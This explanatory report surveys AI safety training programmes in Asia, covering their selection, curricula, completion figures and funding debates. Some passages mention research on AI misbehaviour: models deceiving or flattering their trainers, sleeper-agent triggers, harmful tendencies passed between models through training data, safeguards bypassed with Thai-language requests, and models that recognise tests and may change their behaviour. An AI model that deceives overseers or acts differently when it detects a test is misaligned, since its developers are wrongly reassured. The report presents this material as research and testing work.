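# Training AI safety researchers in Asia: programmes, fellowships and what becomes of the participants

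## What are these programmes for, and why run them in Asia?

AI safety training programmes are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to study, test and govern advanced artificial intelligence. The best-known ones run in London and in Berkeley, California. Since about 2023, small non-profits, universities and governments have set up others in Southeast Asia, India, Nepal, China, Japan and South Korea. Organisers call this work capacity building or field building, by which they mean increasing the number and skill of the people and organisations able to do safety work. Australia has its own AI safety community, so this report covers it only where a programme serves both Australia and Asia.

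AI safety research is technical or policy research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. One example is a project by research fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By Anthropic's account, the fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student preferred owls too. Harmful tendencies passed across in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The finding matters in practice because developers often train new models on the output of old ones.

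AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on claims about how they behave. Suppose a bank in Bangkok wants to offer its customers a chatbot, and the vendor promises that it will refuse to help with fraud. An assurance tester would write a few hundred fraudulent requests in Thai, in English and in a mix of the two, as people really type, then count how many the chatbot answers and report the number to the bank.

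### From reading group to job

People in the field call the stages between first hearing of AI safety and doing paid work in it a talent pipeline. Someone near the start might be a software engineer in Manila who writes good Python, has read something worrying about AI and wonders whether there is a career in AI safety.

She would probably begin with a reading group, which requires no application. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, sorts the field's programmes into a grid by how ready an applicant must be. It puts local groups, weekend hackathons and self-study at the bottom, because anyone can start them this week. Introductory courses with a low bar for entry, such as those of BlueDot Impact, a London organisation, are one step up, and they would teach her the main arguments and vocabulary.

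The next step is a bootcamp, a short, intensive course in technical skills. Many are modelled on ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which takes about 30 people at a time in London. ARENA planned its ninth round, in October and November 2026, as four weeks preceded by an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants build a transformer (the design behind today's language models) and study its internal workings, then spend a week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the third week they write a benchmark and run current models on it, and in the last they do a small research project. On most days they work in pairs through prepared exercises. ARENA puts the exercises online, so an organiser in Manila or Singapore can teach from them without writing a curriculum.

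After the bootcamp she would want a research fellowship, a fixed period of mentored research, usually paid. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a large one based in Berkeley. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work full time for 12 weeks on their own project in Berkeley or London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who keeps projects moving. The mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller research groups, and MATS now offers seven tracks, ranging from experiments on models to policy and biosecurity. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's backing can stay on for another six or twelve months.

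The last stage is a job at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks). ARENA's alumni include engineers at the UK's institute and at Apollo Research and METR, two independent organisations that test AI models.

Few careers follow the ladder so neatly. ARENA reported that eight of the 26 people who finished its eighth round in June 2026 had come from AI safety work or another fellowship, so for them the bootcamp was a detour to pick up skills. The grid's author admits to placing programmes partly by feel, and one reader objected that it puts part-time remote schemes in the same box as competitive full-time ones. Asian organisers nonetheless plan around the ladder. WhiteBox Research, a non-profit in Manila, recruited a co-founder of ARENA as an adviser. Its 2023 funding request, *1.9 FTE for 9 months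 to pilot a training program in Manila*, gave a place at MATS as an example of what a successful trainee would achieve.

### Why not go to London or Berkeley?

The engineer could skip the local programmes and apply abroad, but her odds would be poor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of what is known about hiring in the field, puts acceptance below 3% at many research fellowships, based on its author's unpublished research. The rates for the two programmes above are slightly higher, at 5% or 6%. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer round, and ARENA made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers) from 571 applications for its eighth round. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application), according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program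 for 4 years now*.

Selection this tight very likely also turns away many people who would have done well. At MATS, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but in three cohorts it did not predict how well they then did. Mentors only rate people who were admitted, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is.

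This argument only partly supports running programmes in Asia, because a rejected applicant in Leeds has the same complaint as one in Manila. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If so, the shortage is partly of applicants who meet the standard, and preparatory training would help. Organisers can run such training almost anywhere, and Manila is cheap. WhiteBox's founders put the rent of a furnished one-bedroom flat there at $250 to $400 a month, and added that people in the city speak English and that visa rules for visitors are relaxed.

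Rules on work authorisation and location are a more specific obstacle, and they differ a good deal between programmes. Anthropic's fellowship, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025, is the strictest of the large ones. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to have work authorisation in the US, the UK or Canada and to be in that country throughout, though they could work remotely from there. It did not sponsor visas. A Filipino engineer without that authorisation could not take part, however good she was. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a profile of the scheme on an American careers site, lists the same requirement.

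Other programmes can be done remotely. OpenAI (2026) allows this in its new safety fellowship, and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a part-time scheme that takes place entirely online.

| Programme | Where people work | What an applicant living in Asia faces | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Berkeley, London, or remotely within the US, UK or Canada | Must already have the right to work in one of the three | 4 months, $3,850 a week |
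| MATS | Berkeley or London, sometimes remotely | Any nationality; J-1 visa for Berkeley, no visa support for London | 12 weeks, $1,600 a week plus housing and travel |
| ARENA | London | Must travel; ARENA pays fares and visa costs | 4–5 weeks, no stipend, free housing and food |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Berkeley or remotely | Eligibility rules are on the application form | September 2026 to February 2027, monthly stipend |
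| SPAR | Remotely | No move needed | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week |

The Western programmes are therefore open to Asians, and MATS estimates that roughly half of its fellows are international, but a practical barrier remains. An applicant has to win a place, get a visa, and leave her job and family for a month or a season, and MATS does not allow people on its J-1 visa to take part half-time. The rejection post leaves applicants with visa, location or money problems out of its grid, on the ground that their difficulty has nothing to do with talent. ARENA's eighth intake came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina, so India was the only Asian country represented. That is one small cohort, and ARENA does not break down its applicants by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether few people in Asia applied or few got in.

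### Work that needs people on the spot

Another argument for running programmes in Asia doesn't depend on visa problems. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, point out that requests in less common languages can get past the safeguards of large language models. A weakness in the Thai safeguards therefore puts people everywhere at risk, since a criminal in any country can type in Thai. Developers in the region have begun to respond, for example with Typhoon2-Safety, a classifier that screens generated text in Thai.

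Local knowledge goes beyond language. Criminal groups run large online scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a realistic estimate of how much an AI tool would help these groups must account for how they operate and what limits them. A laboratory in London can hire Thai speakers, which may be enough for translating test questions, but it is harder to hire people who know how scam centres recruit, write their scripts and launder money. Ee and Kraprayoon want foreign governments and AI companies to support talent programmes in the region, with exchanges for doctoral students and senior researchers and free computing time for safety work. Their policy commentary does not estimate how many trained people the region needs.

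Governments need advisers too, and those jobs are even harder to do from elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people working on American AI policy generally have to live in or near Washington and those working on EU policy in Brussels, and that some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. The same must be true of Manila, Jakarta and Hanoi. A fellowship in Berkeley can teach a Vietnamese official a great deal about AI, but it cannot teach the knowledge of Vietnamese ministries that the job also requires. At the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Singapore chaired a session, while Thailand and Vietnam were absent. AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-profit, is working to build policy expertise in the region. DOST-ASTI, a research institute of the Philippine government, describes AISA's aims as developing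 local talent, doing policy research and narrowing the gap between the Global North and South. The need for local advisers is probably the hardest reason for training people in the region to rebut, because it does not depend on how many places London and Berkeley offer.

### Who would teach them?

The main objection is that there are too few mentors. A beginner can learn to build a transformer from exercises, but people mostly learn to choose a question worth asking, or to notice that a result is too good to be true, from someone who has done it before. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that even in a field centred on Berkeley and London, plenty of young researchers are coming through but there are too few senior ones to supervise them. Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision, and the review adds that recent progress in AI is further increasing the demand for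 experience. A new programme for beginners in a city with hardly any senior researchers could produce more of the inexperienced researchers the field already has.

In 2023, WhiteBox sought funding on the website Manifund to teach 10 to 15 people mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In a public comment, Gaurav Yadav noted that only one team member seemed to have formal mentorship or experience in the subject, and wondered whether newcomers might gain more from visiting Berkeley than from a new hub. Renan Araujo also expected the main difficulty to be finding experienced mentors, but decided to give the project $12,000. Araujo's reasons were partly that many talented people cannot get to the main hubs, and partly that the field had tried so few programmes outside them that the attempt itself would be informative.

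WhiteBox Research replied that, for the training half of its programme, the founders would prepare or collect the materials once, have participants study them beforehand, and use the meetings for exercises. This format takes little of senior researchers' time. For the research half, the founders would rely on outside experts until they could supervise participants themselves. They later asked for mentors to meet one or two fellows by video for about 45 minutes a week, and had found three by mid-2024.

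On paper, that is not far short of the weekly hour at MATS. The larger difference is the contact participants have outside that hour. MATS describes daily contact with other fellows and people in the field as a core part of the experience. ARENA's participants rated the value of working at LISA, a London office shared by safety organisations, 9.4 out of 10 on average, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. These are satisfaction scores from 26 people at the end of an enjoyable five weeks, so they prove little about careers, but they do show that participants valued the in-person contact that a video call leaves out.

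Organisers in Singapore have also tried to provide a research environment. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* describes a three-month residency with a research manager and weekly advice from mentors at institutions including Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. The mentors' affiliations also show that the shortage of senior researchers is uneven. Singapore and the big Chinese universities have their own, but Manila had very few in 2023.

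Supporters of the idea have two further worries. Araujo feared that trainees would use their new skills to make AI more powerful. WhiteBox answered that it would not help anyone get a non-safety role at a leading AI company, though no organiser can control what graduates do later. The proposal for the *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* warns that a failed programme would convince Singapore's institutions that AI safety is not a serious subject, which would make the next attempt harder to fund.

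### How the programmes spread

Meetings on AI safety started in Tokyo in 2018. WhiteBox Research began in August 2023, and AI Safety Tokyo, a local discussion group, started the same year. AI Safety Asia followed in 2024. More programmes opened in 2025 and 2026, and the programmes grew more ambitious. WhiteBox had begun with Saturday classes for 13 people, while the first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, scheduled for 21 September to 4 December 2026, offered fellows housing, flights and 5,000 Singapore dollars a month.

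## How do the part-time technical courses work?

Two programmes in the region teach technical AI safety mainly on Saturdays, so that participants can keep working or studying. WhiteBox Research held its first class in Manila in February 2024. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) opened in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025 and recruited in Manila, Tokyo and Singapore a year later. Both ask for roughly 10 to 15 hours a week. WhiteBox picked very young people, many of them new to machine learning, and gave more than half of its five months to research. TARA takes people who can already program well and spends most of its 14 weeks on exercises.

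### How WhiteBox chose and taught its first cohort

WhiteBox spent about a month on publicity. About 27 people attended an online evening about career planning. WhiteBox accepted 13 of the 53 applicants, including four who had attended the evening.

Brian Tan, one of the founders, described three rounds of selection. In the first, applicants solved Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that separates two sets of pictures. They also wrote short essays on two pieces about AI safety, one on how a trained model might come to deceive or flatter the people training it, the other on how a model might evade interpretability tools. The second round consisted of coding problems that were tricky even with help from GPT-4. Such problems would be much harder to devise today. The last round was an unstructured interview, modelled on a podcast by the economist Tyler Cowen.

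These criteria test raw ability more than experience. Participants were between 18 and 26, with an average age of 21, and included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics and a fluent speaker of Lojban, a language built on formal logic. Because the participants were beginners, Tan expected to teach more of the prerequisites than ARENA does, and thought the group might not study interpretability in depth until the research phase.

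The training phase of WhiteBox Research's fellowship ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. Participants met for eight hours each Saturday, and submitted exercises and received feedback through an online system. Kyle Reynoso, a machine-learning engineer, joined as a part-time teaching assistant. WhiteBox offered 10,000 pesos (about $178), or less than a dollar an hour, to everyone who completed the whole fellowship.

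### A weekend project about one neuron

Towards the end of training, the participants formed groups and had two days for a small research project. The winning group's report, "We has an neuron", applied the methods of a 2023 post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, to a new pair of words. Its ungrammatical title is a joking reference to the title of that post.

GPT-2 is an early language model from OpenAI. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it has written the next word. The original investigators wanted to know which part of the model makes that choice. When they gave the large version of GPT-2 a passage about picking apples, it gave "an" a 64% probability of coming next. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model predicted "a".

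They then used a technique called activation patching. They ran the apple text through the model and saved the numbers that each layer computed. Then they ran the lemon text, but overwrote one layer's numbers with the saved ones from the apple run. If the prediction swung back towards "an", that layer had been carrying information that mattered. They scored each swap as

recovery = (patched − lemon) ÷ (apple − lemon),

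where each term is the strength of the model's preference for "an" over "a". A score of 0 means the swap did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

Swapping the block of neurons in layer 31 gave 49% recovery. Swapping only neuron 892 in that block gave 50%, so the block's thousands of other neurons contributed nothing useful. In a further test on about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the model's top guess more often when the neuron was more active, though the pattern was noisy, and other neurons probably help.

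The WhiteBox group searched in the same way for the parts of the model that predict "has" or "have". A pair of openings such as "The dog" and "The dogs" would serve as the apple and the lemon. Participants have to design two inputs that differ in one respect, intervene on the model with TransformerLens (a software library for reading and overwriting a model's internal values), and measure the effect. This is a good experiment for a 21-year-old three months into the subject, but it is a replication, so the question, the method and the software were already available.

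A reader of the original post raised an objection that any trainee in the subject should hear. The reader asked whether the investigators had picked "a" and "an" because the pair happened to work, since anyone who tries enough simple tasks will find one with a tidy result. The investigators answered that it was the first thing they had looked at, and that the patching result on its own held only for one particular prompt.

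### From exercises to research

Ten of the 13 participants went on to the research phase, which ran from 1 June to 31 August 2024. It is unclear from WhiteBox's funding request whether the other three dropped out or fell short of the standard. Six of the ten worked alone, each on a question from the researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Two interned on a project measuring dangerous cyber capabilities, and two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears.

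The open problems were for practice, and Tan expected no immediately useful research from people so new to the field. WhiteBox would count a fellow's work as "substantial progress" only if it was at least as rigorous as the post about "an", and its staff estimated a 54% chance of four such results by the end of September.

Two competitions in May 2024 offer some evidence from outside the programme. Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests, gave third place in one of them to four WhiteBox fellows for a test of whether models refuse to answer dangerous questions. Reynoso, a member of WhiteBox's staff, had advised them. WhiteBox also reported a first place for a project on removing hazardous knowledge from openly available models, but that team of three included Reynoso and only one fellow. Apart invited all five fellows to do further research. Judges with no stake in WhiteBox therefore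 thought well of five of the 13 fellows, though both projects had staff help.

Ten of the 13 participants answered a survey, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending the training phase at 9.5 out of 10. WhiteBox also reported a "net promoter score" of +89, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. With ten answers the score would be a multiple of ten, so it was probably calculated from nine. The average participant's interest in a safety research career rose from "neutral" to "one of my top 3 career plans".

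### What happened to the second cohort?

WhiteBox asked donors for $136,240 to run a second cohort and received enough for a smaller version. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for most of the first cohort, approved $93,200 in September 2024. WhiteBox planned to start teaching that October and aimed for at least 12 people to finish the training and 10 to finish the research. The second cohort was under way when Tan closed the accounts for the earlier grants.

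There is little record of what happened next. WhiteBox had planned a third round from June 2025, open to anyone in Southeast Asia, with two to four weeks of full-time teaching in Manila. *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, an event page from AI Safety Diliman, a newer group at the University of the Philippines, describes Reynoso as WhiteBox's former learning director, who mentored fellows "in the Philippines and across APAC" (Asia-Pacific) and then held a research fellowship at Pivotal Research. This suggests that WhiteBox may have taken people from outside Manila at some point. Neither Tan's updates nor the event page gives the number who finished the second cohort or shows that a third took place.

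Some of the people still work on AI safety, whatever became of the organisation. Lexley Villasis, the third member of the team that won first place in 2024, is president of AI Safety Diliman, which trains early-career people for technical and governance work. Its introductory talk drew 25 people.

### TARA: a London course spread over Saturdays

TARA began as a proposal by Yanni Kyriacos, who had co-founded AI Safety Australia & New Zealand. Kyriacos rejected a full-time bootcamp like ARENA's because of the cost of flying people in and housing them. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, agreed to fund the whole pilot. Kidd said that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily, so the first version of TARA addressed job and family commitments more than visa restrictions. A participant in Manila is more likely to face both obstacles.

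Under the proposal, applicants needed strong Python, a basic grasp of deep learning, and a working knowledge of linear algebra, probability and statistics. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) reports that 46 people applied for the pilot and 21 got in. The organisers started the course only about seven weeks after announcing it, and chose participants from written applications without interviews. Participants paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they completed the course.

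Each Saturday session ran from 9:30 to 5:00 and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked through exercises in pairs, in a room in their own city, while a teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, helped them remotely. Outside the project weeks, they studied for another 3 hours 25 minutes a week on average, bringing the weekly total to about 11 hours. The organisers changed the pairs every week so that people would meet one another. Some participants found that the gap in skill between partners slowed them down.

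### What a participant builds

TARA uses ARENA's exercises and takes about a week to cover one ARENA day. At that pace, all of ARENA would take 25 weeks. TARA had 11 teaching weeks in 2025, so its participants covered a little under half of ARENA.

**Foundations (weeks 1–3).** A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Participants write small networks and study the optimiser, the procedure that trains them. The optimiser measures the network's error, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves each weight the other way:

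new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

If the gradient for one weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the optimiser lowers that weight by 0.2. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

**Transformers and interpretability (weeks 4–8).** Participants learn how a language model is built. In OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a two-week course that also draws on ARENA, participants build the small version of GPT-2. Their code turns each token into a list of numbers, passes information between tokens (attention), transforms the result in blocks of neurons, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Writing each part teaches them what a layer is before they try to patch one.

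Participants then study how models work internally. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. Researchers want such a dictionary because single neurons are often hard to label. For example, the researchers who studied the word "an" picked out a neuron for "though" and found that it also predicted "however".

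Participants struggled most with week 8, which covers OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, not on board positions. Researchers can still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers by training a simple classifier called a probe. They can also alter those numbers to represent a different board and check whether the model's next move changes to match.

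**Reinforcement learning (left out in 2025).** An outline of the *ARENA* chapters starts this part with Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total future reward, Q, of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The chapter then covers proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the program's behaviour directly but limits how much each update can change it, and learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of which answers people prefer.

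TARA dropped the reinforcement learning material for lack of time, and several participants asked for it. Its absence left a significant gap, because developers use reinforcement learning to shape the behaviour of the models that participants hope to study. The organisers listed it among the topics for 2026.

In weeks 9–11, participants learn to design and run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. To measure flattery, for example, a participant could ask a model 200 factual questions, ask them again while stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes. Much of the skill is noticing what else could explain the count. A model that changes its answers at random would also raise it, so the participant needs to ask the questions a third time without stating an opinion.

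**Project (weeks 12–14).** Everyone finishes with a project and presents it. Some participants in 2025 added tests to Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations, and one wrote a test of metacognition, a model's ability to assess its own knowledge. Zac Broeren used probes to intervene on a chess model, much as the Othello exercises do. He later became TARA's technical programme manager. Gardner-Challis and Castaing think offering ready-made project ideas might improve the results, because participants have little time to find a question in three weeks.

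### Completion and satisfaction

Of the 21 people who started TARA in 2025, 19 finished (90%), above the target of 80%. Finishing required attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completing a project. That is a high rate for a free course that takes up three months of Saturdays, and the deposit may have helped.

All 19 finishers answered the final survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9.43 out of 10. All of them were very or extremely satisfied with how the organisers ran it, and 16 were very or extremely satisfied with the help they got with projects. Seven thought 14 weeks was about right, seven thought it was a little too long and five thought it was a little too short. Fifteen were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before, and one was less motivated, mainly because the material was so hard.

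Some of these numbers are different in TARA's advertising. The organisers later announced that 94% of participants would recommend the course, apparently treating the average score of 9.43 as a share of people. They also said that 89% were more motivated, but the original figure was 15 out of 19, or 79%. By July 2026 they were quoting 90% for recommendation and 95% for satisfaction with the management, without saying how many people had answered.

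Even with proper denominators, scores like these cannot show that anyone learned to do research. The two people who left did not take the final survey, and they were the most likely to have been unhappy. Those who stayed had given up their Saturdays for a free course run partly by volunteers, and few people in that position would give it a low score. TARA also asked participants every week how confident they were that they could explain the material to a newcomer, and most were moderately to very confident. But confident people can be wrong, so a marked exercise or an outside reader's assessment of the projects would be better evidence.

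Participants also put their chance of finishing the ARENA material alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or less. Gardner-Challis and Castaing conclude that the structure of the course "proved essential", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from guesses by people who had just finished with help. Still, more people plausibly get through the Othello week when a partner is waiting for them in a room at 9:30 than when they study alone online.

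### Which cities has TARA reached?

The listing *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*, which had a January deadline, named seven cities for TARA's first round of 2026: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Tokyo and Taipei. Shortly before the course began, Taipei was no longer on the list, and the organisers had accepted about 75 people across the other six cities and were trying to fill nine more places. The first working Saturday was 14 March.

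The other six cities therefore had participants and a start date, so the course very probably ran there. The organisers did not break the 75 down by city. An even split would give about 12 per city and about 37 in Manila, Tokyo and Singapore together. But Sydney and Melbourne had started a year earlier, so the Asian share could be well below half.

The organisers named twelve possible cities for the second round of 2026, which had an application deadline of 26 July. They tried Taipei again and added Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland. The final choice would depend on the number and strength of applicants. In August they were still hiring teachers, who had to be able to work in Australian, New Zealand or Indian time zones. That suggests they expected at least one Indian group, though it doesn't establish that one met.

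### Two ways to spend a Saturday

| | WhiteBox, first cohort (2024) | TARA, first cohort (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied / accepted | 53 / 13 (25%) | 46 / 21 (46%) |
| Selection | Puzzles, essays, coding test, interview | Written application |
| Help with research | Outside mentors for most fellows | Remote teaching assistant, organisers and peers |
| Time for research | 13 weeks, about 130–195 hours | 3 weeks, about 30–45 hours |
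| Progress | 10 of 13 reached the research phase | 19 of 21 finished the course |

The research hours are estimates based on the 10 to 15 hours a week that both programmes asked for. The two progress figures measure different things because WhiteBox's ten participants still had three months of research left, while TARA's 19 had finished.

After the pilot, TARA's organisers said they would consider using coding tests and interviews to select participants, as WhiteBox does. The trouble with mismatched pairs is a good reason to do so. The value of WhiteBox's puzzles is harder to judge. They may well find clever people with no background, but nobody has published a comparison of applicants' scores with the research they later produced.

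The larger difference is in mentoring. WhiteBox wanted 45 minutes a week from each outside mentor, but under Kyriacos's original plan for TARA, up to six participants would share about an hour and a half of a teaching assistant's time, or 15 minutes each in a full group. Fifteen minutes is enough to explain why the code does not run or why the Othello probe gives nonsense, but hardly enough to guide someone's research.

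TARA needs less from senior researchers than WhiteBox does, which helps explain why it could plan for a dozen cities while WhiteBox's first two cohorts stayed in Manila. For 2026 TARA divided its cities into three clusters, each with a remote assistant responsible for about 26 people in two cities. Assistants can live anywhere, as long as they know the ARENA material and are free on Saturdays in the right time zone. Gardner-Challis and Castaing believe the format could train more than 1,000 people a year. Most of those people would reach the next stage with about three weeks of research experience.

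## What do Singapore's full-time bootcamps and fellowship offer?

People who can take time off work or study can do more than a Saturday course, and most of the full-time options in Singapore involve the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH). ML4Good, a nine-day bootcamp, came to the city in September 2025. Local organisers planned the Research Engineering Camp for Alignment Practitioners (RECAP), four weeks of ARENA's exercises, for June 2025, but no public record shows that it took place. SASH then announced its own fellowship for autumn 2026, for people who already do research.

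| | RECAP | ML4Good Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2–27 June 2025 (planned) | 20–28 September 2025 | 21 September–4 December 2026 |
| Places | 12 (planned) | 14 | Not published |
| Intended for | Engineers and students with strong technical skills | People still deciding whether to enter the field | Researchers with a track record |
| Time for own research | A final project | About 10 hours | Most of 11 weeks |

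### An office in Chinatown

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) is a non-profit that runs a shared office and events, much as LISA does in London. It counted 112 guests at its launch party, where members gave short talks about their work. The speakers came from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI, so the first members already had jobs in or near AI safety, and the office gave them people to work alongside.

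Its founder, Miro Pluckebaum (also spelled Plueckebaum), has worked on both sides of the divide the fellowship is meant to bridge. He led data analytics products at ByteDance in Beijing and Singapore, studied at Tsinghua University, and now works with two British AI governance groups, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile, *Miro Pluckebaum*.

In 2025 the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) looked for a full-time head. Its job advertisement, *Executive Director*, offered 120,000 to 150,000 Singapore dollars and listed designing and launching a residency programme among the main duties. SASH did not offer visa sponsorship, so candidates had to be able to work in Singapore already. The fellowship it announced the following year is very probably that residency.

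Non-members also come to the office for events. Spectra's *[Reading Group] AI Safety*, a session by a SASH-affiliated group, required no preparation. Its main text was the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for the field. SASH held a more formal discussion of the same document with two other non-profits, Concordia AI and Safe AI Forum, and with support from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. The invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, asked researchers and policymakers what was working and what was missing.

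One project that developed at SASH is Neo Research, an independent group that tests new AI models. Its founder, Clement Neo, had spoken at the launch party for Apart Research. By September 2025 Neo was a researcher at Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025).

Neo Research tests how well models withstand attacks, whether they stay honest under pressure and how they behave when they can act on their own. It also tests for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only because it has spotted the test, its developers can be wrongly reassured. AI Safety Speaker events announced a talk by Neo, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, with results for two Chinese models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 showed evaluation awareness in 60% of test instances and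 DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17%.

If the researchers relied mainly on written reasoning, part of the gap between 60% and 17% could come from how much each model writes down. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a fictional scenario, but a model can presumably detect a test without writing that down.

Neo Research shows that a small group in Singapore can do work that the field needs and newspapers cover. But it is weak evidence that bootcamps work, because its founder had worked at two safety organisations before starting it.

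### Did RECAP ever run?

RECAP was meant to turn good local engineers into safety researchers. In their Manifund proposal, the organisers sought software engineers moving into AI safety, postgraduates in computer science or mathematics, and people already considering a job at the Singapore institute. The 12 participants would study transformers, interpretability and evaluations, then finish with projects that might become papers. The plan left out ARENA's reinforcement learning material, as did TARA's first course.

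Two of the people behind it had relevant experience. One had been through both ARENA and MATS and had run fellowships at two Singapore universities, with eight fellows in each cohort. The other was a research engineer at the Singapore institute who had written papers on interpretability and would oversee the curriculum and final projects. A co-founder of WhiteBox Research advised them. The institute was already paying the project director's salary and had granted Jonathan Ng, one of the organisers, about 30,000 Singapore dollars for programmes aimed at university students. The institute would also have hired some of the graduates if all had gone well.

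The organisers were in a hurry because undergraduates were free in June and the next chance would not come until December or later. They also hoped that an early success would persuade government agencies to back the field. The first reason does not fit well with their list of intended participants, which names postgraduates and working engineers. Engineers usually cannot take four weeks off at short notice.

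To discourage people from dropping out, the organisers proposed paying participants who reached certain milestones or completed the course, but the basic budget of about $15,300 had no money for stipends. They also planned to have participants work in pairs, as ARENA and TARA do, so that anyone who stopped coming would let a partner down. To keep graduates involved, they planned to introduce them to mentors and fellowships and offer them a place in the community at SASH.

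RECAP probably did not run as planned, and it has no known results. Nobody appears to have published a list of participants, a final project or a graduate's account of the four weeks. The first version of the proposal had no bids from donors when it appeared on Manifund as *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*. The organisers could have found the money elsewhere, perhaps from the institute, but they wanted a visible success above all and would probably have announced one.

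### Who should get a free place?

The proposal's most lasting result may be the debate beneath it, part of which was about attribution. Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed that the organisers had copied passages and targets from TARA's funding proposal without saying so, and that "STARA" was "TARA" with an S in front. Ng admitted it and wrote to Yanni Kyriacos to apologise. Kyriacos asked for an acknowledgement and a different name, and STARA became RECAP.

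Commenting on TARA, Kidd pointed out that any programme that trains machine-learning engineers may produce people who go on to make AI more capable instead of safer, so organisers should choose applicants for their values as well as their technical skill. Chris Leong agreed and added that many people would love a free machine-learning bootcamp but few of them care much about AI safety, so without a filter the programme would spend much of its effort on people who were never going to enter the field.

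Leong considered trying to win participants over during the course, but doubted it would work. ARENA's material is so intensive that it leaves participants little time to rethink their worldview, and Leong preferred programmes that do one thing well. If Singapore had too few people who already cared about safety, the organisers could run an introductory programme like ML4Good or Condor Camp, which Leong understood to combine technical training with outreach.

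Ng's public replies dealt only with the copying. The proposal promised screening tasks and a trial workshop, but both were meant to find people with enough technical ability. Two of the three groups it hoped to recruit, engineers moving into safety and people considering the institute, would have come with some interest in the subject, but the third, postgraduates in mathematics, might not have. The organisers may have had an undisclosed filter, because Leong had advised them not to reveal too much. Applicants who know how an organiser tests for sincerity can prepare the right answers.

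WhiteBox responded to the same worry by saying it would not help graduates get non-safety jobs at leading AI companies. That only rules out introductions and references, so it does not keep out applicants who want the training and can find a job on their own. WhiteBox's application essays on AI safety probably did more to deter them, since the essays are a lot of work for someone who only wants to learn how a transformer works. Leong's filter could be as simple as essays like these.

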